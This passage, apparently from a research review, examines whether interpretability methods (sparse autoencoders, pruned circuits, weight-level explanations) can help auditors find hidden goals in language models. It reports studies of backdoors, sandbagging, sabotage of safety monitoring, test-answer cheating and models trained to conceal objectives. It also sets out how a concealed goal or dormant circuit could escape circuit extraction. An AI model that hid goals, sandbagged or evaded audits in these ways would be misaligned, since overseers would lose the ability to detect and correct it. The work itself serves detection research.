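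Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this score can be very misleading. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, so 70% to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers can lie along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction gets a high score even if it does poorly on the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models tested, that share ranged from 12% to 33%.

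The features were also unstable. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match when the researchers trained another autoencoder from a different random start. Delisle and Tan largely fixed this by removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then had a match. The change reduced the unexplained variance outside the main direction by about a third for Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models tested.

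Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Some were common, while the rarest appeared in about three in a million examples. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

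Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real model while keeping some of their parts at or near random starting values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on how easily their features could be explained (0.87 against 0.90) and on using features to edit the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. The result doesn't show that the usual features are meaningless, because the partly random autoencoders still learned something. The artificial test is more worrying for an auditor looking for a backdoor, because a feature that detects a rare trigger is the kind these autoencoders are most likely to miss.

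## Checking that a circuit is the one the model uses

A circuit that is easy to read may still be unfaithful to the model, because the pruning method of Gao and colleagues doesn't reward a circuit for solving a task the way the full model does. Earlier researchers applied similar methods to image networks with random weights, which had never learned the task, and still found parts that performed it well.

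### Drori's replication

Jacob Drori tested whether this happens in weight-sparse language models in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse models, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The sparse models had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and the dense one had 1.4 million. Drori then extracted circuits for three tasks:

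- choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase like "when leo ran to the beach"
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged"
- deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark or a full stop

Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but they failed in four ways when Drori compared them with the full models.

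Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori changed the first task so that the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Training on ordinary stories should not teach a model this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but 30 is still very few. An auditor who saw only that circuit could conclude that the model links female names with the word "when".

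A circuit could leave out an attention pattern that the full model uses. When the full model chooses between "he" and "she", one attention head attends from the last word to the name. The circuit for this task contains none of the nodes that determine where the head attends, so in the circuit the head attends equally to everything before it. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to other words, so an average over the whole text mostly reflects the name. Someone reading the circuit would wrongly conclude that the full model also averages over the text instead of looking up the name.

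Nodes could also have different meanings in the pruned and full models. One node in a circuit for choosing between "him" and "her" was negative for female names after pruning, but positive for male names in the full model. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

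In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) found a more extreme change in GPT-2, a dense model. Earlier researchers had mapped a circuit of 26 attention heads that helps the model choose the right name to complete a sentence. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place, but the heads that normally promote the right name now worked against it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. This experiment was meant to damage the model, whereas circuit extraction tries to preserve performance, but in both cases the effect of a remaining component depends on which others remain.

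Drori's last test used inputs slightly different from those used for pruning. In the "him" or "her" examples used for pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so a model could answer correctly either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works on prompts with two male or two female names. The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule.

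Drori pruned this model 100 times, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule. An auditor who pruned the model only once could easily have ended up with one that did.

### How removing parts can create a mechanism

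One reason for these failures is that a search can remove several parts that all matter, as long as their effects cancel each other out. A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems with another method, pointed this out.

A change to the invoice example shows how this could hide something. Suppose the network's score is

$$s - o + 2k - 2m,$$

where $k$ is 1 if the payee is the special account, as before, and $m$ is 1 if the payee is that account and a reviewer will see the invoice. The network approves everything from the account unless a reviewer will see it. If reviewers see all the account's invoices in the auditor's sample, then $k$ and $m$ are always equal there. Removing both changes nothing, and pruning returns the harmless circuit $s - o$. The weights on $k$ and $m$ aren't dormant on this sample, because both inputs are active whenever the account appears. The circuit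 leaves them out only because they cancel.

Normalisation can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard overall size. Suppose many nodes each add 1 to the signal for the correct answer, and the final layer divides by an overall size of 10, so each node contributes 0.1. If pruning removes most of the network and the overall size falls to 2, each remaining node contributes 0.5. A few nodes can then produce as strong a signal as many did in the full network.

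Drori confirmed that the overall size fell after pruning, then tried freezing the normalisation, which means recording the number the full model divides by at each point and using the same numbers in the pruned model. With freezing, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 1.3 million nonzero weights, but worse in the one with 0.5 million. The worse result surprised Drori, who suggested that the pruning settings for that model might have been unlucky. Freezing removes one source of error, but it doesn't by itself make a circuit faithful.

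Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used a similar correction to compare vision transformers before and after weight pruning. In each circuit, every normalisation step had to divide by at least as much as it did in the full model. Agreement between circuits and their models was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the correction, agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for models with 90% of their weights removed. Leaving out the correction would therefore have made the sparse models' circuits look smaller than they were relative to the dense model's.

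With the correction, and with circuits that matched their models equally well, the circuits contained on average 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the sparse models, so sparsity had not made them smaller. However, Zhang removed weights from a network already trained without sparsity, and suggests that training with sparsity from the start may organise the computation differently. The result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, but it's a good reason to repeat their comparison with the normalisation frozen.

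### Zero or average

Gao and colleagues held nodes removed from a circuit at their average activation, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori later had doubts about using zeros. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". One commenter was surprised, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits.

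If a node has the same value on every input, holding it at its average preserves its effect, so the circuit doesn't need to include the node. Setting it to zero removes the effect, so the circuit must include the node or get the signal from somewhere else. Using averages can therefore leave parts of the network that always give the same output out of the circuit, but using zeros is more likely to put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

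The choice of inputs to average over also matters, because averaging over the task's own examples hides anything they have in common, while averaging over general text hides less. The forum post *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments differ and finds that faithfulness scores for three published circuits are highly sensitive to such details. A score therefore means little unless the researchers say exactly what they replaced and with what.

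Gao and colleagues acknowledge that average ablation is an imperfect test, but argue that its flaws do little harm in practice. They say that unusual combinations of activations matter only if the circuit depends on the removed nodes, and that even then these combinations should hurt performance much more often than they help. This argument is less reassuring for a pruned circuit than for one chosen at random, because pruning searches a huge number of combinations of nodes for the ones that perform best. It can therefore find the rare cases where an unusual combination of activations helps. Drori's nonsense circuit shows that such cases exist, at least when removed nodes are set to zero.

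They also prefer replacing a node's activation with its average to activation patching, which replaces it with its value on a paired example. In their variable-type task, both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### Removing the circuit instead of keeping it

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found were both necessary and sufficient for their tasks. Necessity rules out a circuit made of parts that the model doesn't need for the task.

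But a part can be necessary without working the way the circuit suggests. In Drori's example, removing the nodes that carry information about the name would probably damage the full model's answers, but that wouldn't show whether the attention head looks up the name or averages over the whole text.

More than one circuit can pass both tests. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same name-choosing task, penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time when the researchers set all other connections to zero. The two had only 96 connections in common, or 4.1% of the connections in either. When the researchers removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than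 guessing between two names.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a circuit should be seen as one of many valid mechanisms the model has for the task. Drori's results suggest that the search may instead create some of these mechanisms by removing the parts that normally interfere with them. In either case, an auditor who has read one circuit may have missed another that also affects the answer. GPT-2 is dense, and a model with far fewer connections might have fewer alternative circuits.

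Redundancy can also make a circuit fail the second test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple stories. Fourteen of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the next word, but removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less for only 11 of the 16 prompts. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, so the same word must have been supported by other pathways, which an auditor would also need to read.

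In a different test, Zhang removed 70% of a vision model's weights without retraining it, then restored only the removed weights that were in the dense model's circuit for one class of image. With one pruning method, this undid 93% of the damage, measured across 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. This is good evidence that the circuits contain what the model depends on, though it doesn't show how they work.

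### Stricter tests

The commenter who explained how removed parts can cancel also suggested a way to catch it. Instead of removing everything outside the circuit at once, researchers can remove some of it and leave the rest working. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make this part of their definition of faithfulness. The important parts of a network should be sufficient for its output whichever other parts are also present. If $C$ is the circuit and $\mathcal{L}(S)$ is the loss when only the parts in $S$ are working, ordinary pruning checks $\mathcal{L}(C)$. The stricter test checks the worst case,

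$$\max_{S \supseteq C} \mathcal{L}(S),$$

over every set $S$ that contains the circuit.

In the invoice example, removing only $m$ makes the network approve unsigned invoices from the special account, and removing only $k$ makes it reject signed ones. Either error shows that the circuit $s - o$ is incomplete. Choosing at random whether to remove each of the two inputs would expose the problem half the time. But if there were 20 parts and only one combination of removals exposed the problem, random choice would find it about once in a million tries. Adversarial ablation instead uses gradients to search for the most damaging combinations.

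Bushnaq and colleagues used a method based on this idea to split the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple components. In a forum post announcing the work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they report that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which components mattered. They think this casts some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find. However, the commenter warned that an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on particular inputs, and recommended making it choose one pattern of removals for a whole batch.

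Causal scrubbing tests a claim about what each node represents. If a node only records that a string opened with a double quotation mark, then replacing its value with the one from another double-quoted string should make no difference. Replacing the values of nodes outside the circuit with values from unrelated text, which vary far more than the averages used in average ablation, should also make no difference. Gao and colleagues say that some variant of causal scrubbing is necessary for full confidence in a circuit. Their circuits passed the test for nodes inside the circuit on some tasks but not others, and early experiments suggested that the test for nodes outside it was much harder to pass than average ablation. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but possibly too strict.

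Other checks take much less work. An auditor can compare each node's activations before and after pruning, repeat the search from different starting points, and run a nonsense task as a control. The auditor can also use the circuit to predict the full model's errors, as Gao and colleagues did with the list circuit. Successful predictions are better evidence of faithfulness than a circuit's size or task loss, but Gao and colleagues report them for only one of the three circuits they analysed by hand.

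The paper by Gao and colleagues has since appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Its conference abstract still describes the circuits as validated "with considerable rigor" and doesn't mention Drori's criticism. Drori thinks the results show that the pruning algorithm is flawed but don't count against sparse training. The next steps, in Drori's view, are to find a better measure of faithfulness, build it into pruning, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the 16-fold difference is a finding about the circuits that pruning selects, which may not be the ones the models use.

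### How a goal can drop out of the circuit

An unfaithful circuit could mislead an auditor even on a well-chosen task. Suppose a model answers questions correctly only because it has concluded that this serves a concealed goal, and the auditor extracts a circuit from examples where the model reasons this way. The model reaches the same conclusion every time, so pruning can hold that conclusion at its average value and remove the reasoning behind it, leaving only the parts that find the right answer.

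In the extracted circuit, a fixed "yes" replaces the reasoning, as in Christiano's example, but the full model still has the reasoning. Because pruning penalises every node, it favours the circuit without the goal. That circuit would also pass the necessity test, since the model can't answer correctly without the nodes that find the answer.

Some of the stricter tests might reveal the omission. Setting the removed nodes to zero would also delete the "yes", so the circuit would need another source for it, but a node with a constant output could be enough. Adversarial ablation would reveal the omission if disabling part of the reasoning turned the "yes" into a "no". Swapping in values from other inputs would not reveal it if the model had reached the same conclusion on all of them.

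The pruning target also affects whether the circuit found is the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues reward circuits for giving the correct answer. Zhang instead rewards them for matching the model's own decisions, because a circuit trained on correct answers can fix mistakes that the model makes. If a model deliberately answered 5% of questions wrongly, pruning for correct answers would penalise any circuit that reproduced the sabotage. Pruning to match the model's decisions would at least favour keeping the parts that produce those wrong answers.

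## Measuring how much of the network has been inspected

Even a faithful circuit is evidence only about the part of the network it contains. So an auditor who has found no concealed goal needs to know the coverage, the share of the network's nonzero weights or circuits that people have inspected and understood.

### Starting from tasks or from weights

Gao and colleagues start from a task, so they can find only circuits for behaviour that somebody thought to evoke, and these cover very little of a model. The components of the three circuits they read by hand, including the parts of the list circuit they left out as redundant, have 1,641 connections in total. That would be less than 0.2% of a model with a million nonzero weights.

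Explaining the nonzero weights one at a time could in principle cover every mechanism, including those nobody would have thought to write a task for.

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim automated such a search in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models and applied the same four steps to each weight:

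1. Run the model on a body of text with and without the weight, and measure how much its prediction changes at each token.
2. Collect the places that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Ask a language model for 100 short Python functions that describe these places. Each function takes a position in a text and returns true if the weight should matter there.
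4. Score all the functions and keep the best.

The score measures how well a function $f$ picks out the places where the weight has its effect. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight works only where $f$ is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it works only where $f$ is false. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0},$$

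$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If keeping the weight only where the function is true gives a loss of 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the function is false gives a loss of 2.0008, inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and 1 − inverse (0.8), so it is 0.8.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75. The function must also be true for at least one token, but no more than half of them. Without that upper limit, a function that is always true would get a perfect score.

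### How many weights have an explanation

A function can fit the text it came from without describing the weight, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested each one on new text. Their strictest measure uses ten new samples. It counts a weight only if its average score passes the threshold and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get. The percentages of sampled weights that passed were:

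| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The study's published summaries give higher figures. Its conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the results for one new sample, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The abstract of the full paper gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns and isn't explained in the paper. The results for ten new samples are the safest basis for estimating coverage, and they show the clearest advantage for sparse models.

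The explanations are mostly simple. One weight in the model by Gao and colleagues matters where the current token is "import" or "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the functions that explain them separate cases such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Explaining a weight in the string-closing circuit takes a little more context, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best function limited to the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use earlier tokens scored 0.83.

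These functions describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. They also rarely depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and they can't easily express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find. In a comparison of four language models, the share of weights that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger models explained more. The percentages also exclude attention weights, which carry information between positions and would presumably matter for a goal that depends on context.

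### Weights with no measurable effect

The method can't explain a dormant weight. For the weight on $k$ in the invoice example, $L_\varnothing$ equals $L_0$ on ordinary invoices, so the formulas for recovery and inverse divide by zero. There are also no affected invoices to show the language model.

A weight that seems to do nothing is still on the list of nonzero weights, and its presence there might be a warning sign. Sparse training leaves few nonzero weights, so an auditor could reasonably ask why this one remains.

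But many harmless weights probably look the same. In Drori's sparse model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights. They analysed the 20 with the largest effects and found that the other 66 (77%) had effects too small to distinguish from measurement noise on 5,000 sequences of text.

One neuron is a poor basis for an estimate, but if the same share held across a model with a million nonzero weights, about 770,000 of them would have no measurable effect. If a dormant circuit used 50 of those, only about 1 in 15,000 of the weights under suspicion would belong to it.

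A weight that plays no part in a concealed goal can look unused for several reasons. Separate quotas and minimum connection counts can keep useless weights in place. Another weight may do the same job, so removing either one alone changes little. The weight may also help only on rare inputs. If removing it raises the loss by 1 on one token in 10 million, the average loss rises by 0.0000001, a tenth of the level that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat as noise.

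An auditor could shorten the list by measuring each weight's largest effect on any single token, which would identify weights that help with rare facts. Size should also be informative, since weight decay makes a large weight with no effect more surprising than a small one. Such a large weight may have become inactive late in training or be redundant.

It may also respond to something that is in the training data but missing from the auditor's text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a different collection of Python code because the training data for the model by Gao and colleagues isn't public. A model's developer could repeat the test on the real training data and remove many harmless weights from the list. Nobody appears to have measured how many would remain, or whether they would include a planted dormant circuit.

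### The chance of finding part of a circuit

Suppose auditors understand 15% of a model's nonzero weights, and that these are a random sample. The chance that they understand none of the weights in a nine-weight circuit is

$$0.85^9 \approx 0.23,$$

or 23%. For a 50-weight circuit, the chance is only 0.03%. At first sight this is encouraging, since a concealed goal would probably need a fairly large circuit and auditors would almost certainly understand some part of it.

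Understanding the whole circuit is a different matter. The chance of understanding all nine weights is

$$0.15^9 \approx 0.00000004,$$

or about 4 in 100 million. To have an even chance, auditors would need to understand 93% of the model's weights, and for a 50-weight circuit they would need to understand 98.6%.

However, the weights that people understand are not a random sample. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain about a quarter of the weights with large effects on ordinary text, but far fewer of those with small effects. Their method has no chance of explaining any weight in a dormant circuit, no matter how many weights the circuit has. An active goal does affect ordinary text, but it may depend on abstract conditions, such as whether anybody will check an answer. Functions of a few neighbouring tokens are unlikely to capture such conditions, so the chance of explaining these weights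 may be well below 15%.

Auditors may also understand weights in clusters, because weights in the same circuit often respond to similar things. In the extreme case, they would understand either all of a circuit's weights or none, so with 15% coverage they would miss a nine-weight circuit completely 85% of the time and understand all of it 15% of the time. The true figures could lie anywhere between these and those for a random sample.

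Auditors can also understand a weight in a circuit without recognising what the circuit is for. Suppose the invoice network receives each payee's account number as nine separate digits and uses one weight for each digit to detect the special account. With 15% coverage, auditors would understand one or two of these weights on average. They might correctly learn that one matters when the third digit is 4, but this would look like an ordinary part of reading account numbers, because only the combination of weights shows that the network singles out one account.

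### The labour of reading everything

Reading every circuit by hand is impractical for all but very small models. If a model's 10 million nonzero weights divide into circuits of 100 weights each, with no overlap, it has 100,000 circuits. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each of theirs. At that rate, one researcher working 250 days a year would need 400 years.

This is probably optimistic, because Gao and colleagues chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. Real circuits also share weights, so there could be many more than 100,000 of them, and researchers would have to study how they interact.

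Applying the automated method of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim to 10 million weights would mean generating and testing a billion candidate functions. If the success rate stayed at 15%, this would produce 1.5 million explanations. One person spending ten seconds on each could read them all in about two working years, and a team could do it in weeks. But the other 8.5 million weights would still have no explanation, and the reader would still need to work out how the explained ones fit together.

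### When one clue is enough

An auditor may not need to understand every weight in a goal's circuit. A single clue can be enough if it suggests a hypothesis that the auditor can test on the model's behaviour. A goal that affects many ordinary decisions should leave many clues.

Researchers study this using auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model that exploited flaws in reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes one such target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation produces dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe.

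*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the objective. The teams used several techniques, including inspecting the active features of sparse autoencoders, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026).

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later version of the game in which an AI agent played the auditor. The agent could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, though, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.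 An outside auditor might also lack the training data.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a useful internal clue. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to have a similar objective and to hide it. Automated questioning almost never got the model to reveal the objective, even when the questioner knew what it was. But one autoencoder feature linked behaviours that would otherwise seem unrelated. It was active when the model quoted a country's population for no good reason, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote.

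The researchers looked for the feature using prompts from the data that had taught the model this behaviour, an advantage a real auditor wouldn't have. In the original Llama model, the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its meaning wasn't obvious. The researchers didn't run an auditing game and are unsure whether finding the feature would have led a team to the objective.

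### Reading internals compared with testing behaviour

Interpretability tools look less useful in larger experiments. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models were also trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

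The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 52% and 58% without access to the target's internals.

Tools that read or changed internal activations helped mainly with the easiest group of models, where they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the strongest training against confession, they made the agent slightly less successful. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they did help with models in the easiest group that opposed AI regulation. These models had features related to AI governance, and seeing them raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. With two of the prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16.

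The agent also failed to use some of the evidence that the autoencoders provided. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoders revealed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures with evidence from behavioural tests, so the problem isn't limited to interpretability.

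Limited coverage may be another reason for the weak results. The autoencoder tool recorded the model's activations on 50 general prompts, so it could not show a feature that none of those prompts activated. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped to find it, but a prompting tool that made the model write the user's messages did, because the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic.

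Interpretability should be more useful when a model doesn't explain itself honestly. *Pando* (Zhong and Muhamed, 2026) tested this with 720 models that followed hidden decision rules and explained them accurately, falsely or not at all. AI agents then tried to predict each model's decisions from ten examples. When the explanations were accurate, questioning the model worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based estimates of which inputs matter improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

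The results also depend on the behaviour and on how researchers trained it into the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models with planted biases in medical decisions. All three of their interpretability tools helped the auditing agent find racial bias, but one made the agent worse at finding age bias. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares models that learned the same behaviour in different ways, and reports large differences in how easily interpretability methods detect it, even when the models show it equally strongly.

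This makes it hard to predict what would happen with a goal that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of tools in auditing games carry over to naturally occurring behaviours. No published auditing game appears to have used a weight-sparse model. Such a model could give auditors better internal clues than an autoencoder does, but that is untested.

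### Auditing models that hide their abilities or sabotage work

Two other games show how much the outcome depends on whether the model tries to hide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on some tests. The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones.

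The probes did better than behavioural tests, correctly indicating deception in a sandbagging model on many tasks. But they also gave false alarms on harmless models that the opposing team had trained to have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, so the auditors couldn't tell which results to trust.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

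Auditors did much better in a game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Three of the five models sabotaged work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or disabling safety monitoring, but had not been trained to hide this from auditors. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor used these conversations to classify all five models correctly within two hours, without inspecting the models' internals.

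The agent's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear sabotage by the other two, and in some cases the model had stated its intention, but this evidence was lost among thousands of other conversations. An automated explanation of millions of weights could have the same problem, because a correct description of a suspicious weight is useful only if somebody notices it.

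### Searching without the trigger

Behaviour that appears only under unknown conditions remains the hardest to find, but an auditor who can guess the behaviour may not need to know the conditions. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, researchers trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks produced the bad behaviour equally often in these models and in harmless comparison models.

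The researchers then trained 5% of each model's parameters on examples that showed the bad behaviour openly and didn't mention the lack of review. Each model that already had the hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its harmless counterpart did. An auditor using this method doesn't need to understand the model's circuits, but does have to guess the behaviour or something related to it. The researchers haven't compared this method with others in a realistic audit.

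andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to find the conditions for a behaviour they already knew about. They trained small backdoors into Llama 3.1 8B, such as a fixed refusal whenever a request involved fruit. They then looked for changes to the model's internal activations that would produce the refusal without any mention of fruit, and used autoencoder features to interpret those changes.

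This worked for the simple backdoors. In a blind test, a researcher who knew only the model's fixed response found that requests about astrology triggered it. Getting from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes. However, the responses contained hints, such as this one's mention of pseudoscience. The methods failed in more realistic settings. For example, one model was trained on invented research to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, and the methods could not recover the connection to peanuts.

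In a weight-sparse model, an auditor could apply the same idea to units that stay inactive on ordinary text, by switching them on and watching what the model does. In the invoice example, setting $k$ to 1 would reveal that the network approves unsigned invoices from the special account. A mechanism that needs several units at once would be much harder to find this way, because 2,000 inactive units form about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three, and most combinations would probably produce nothing or nonsense.
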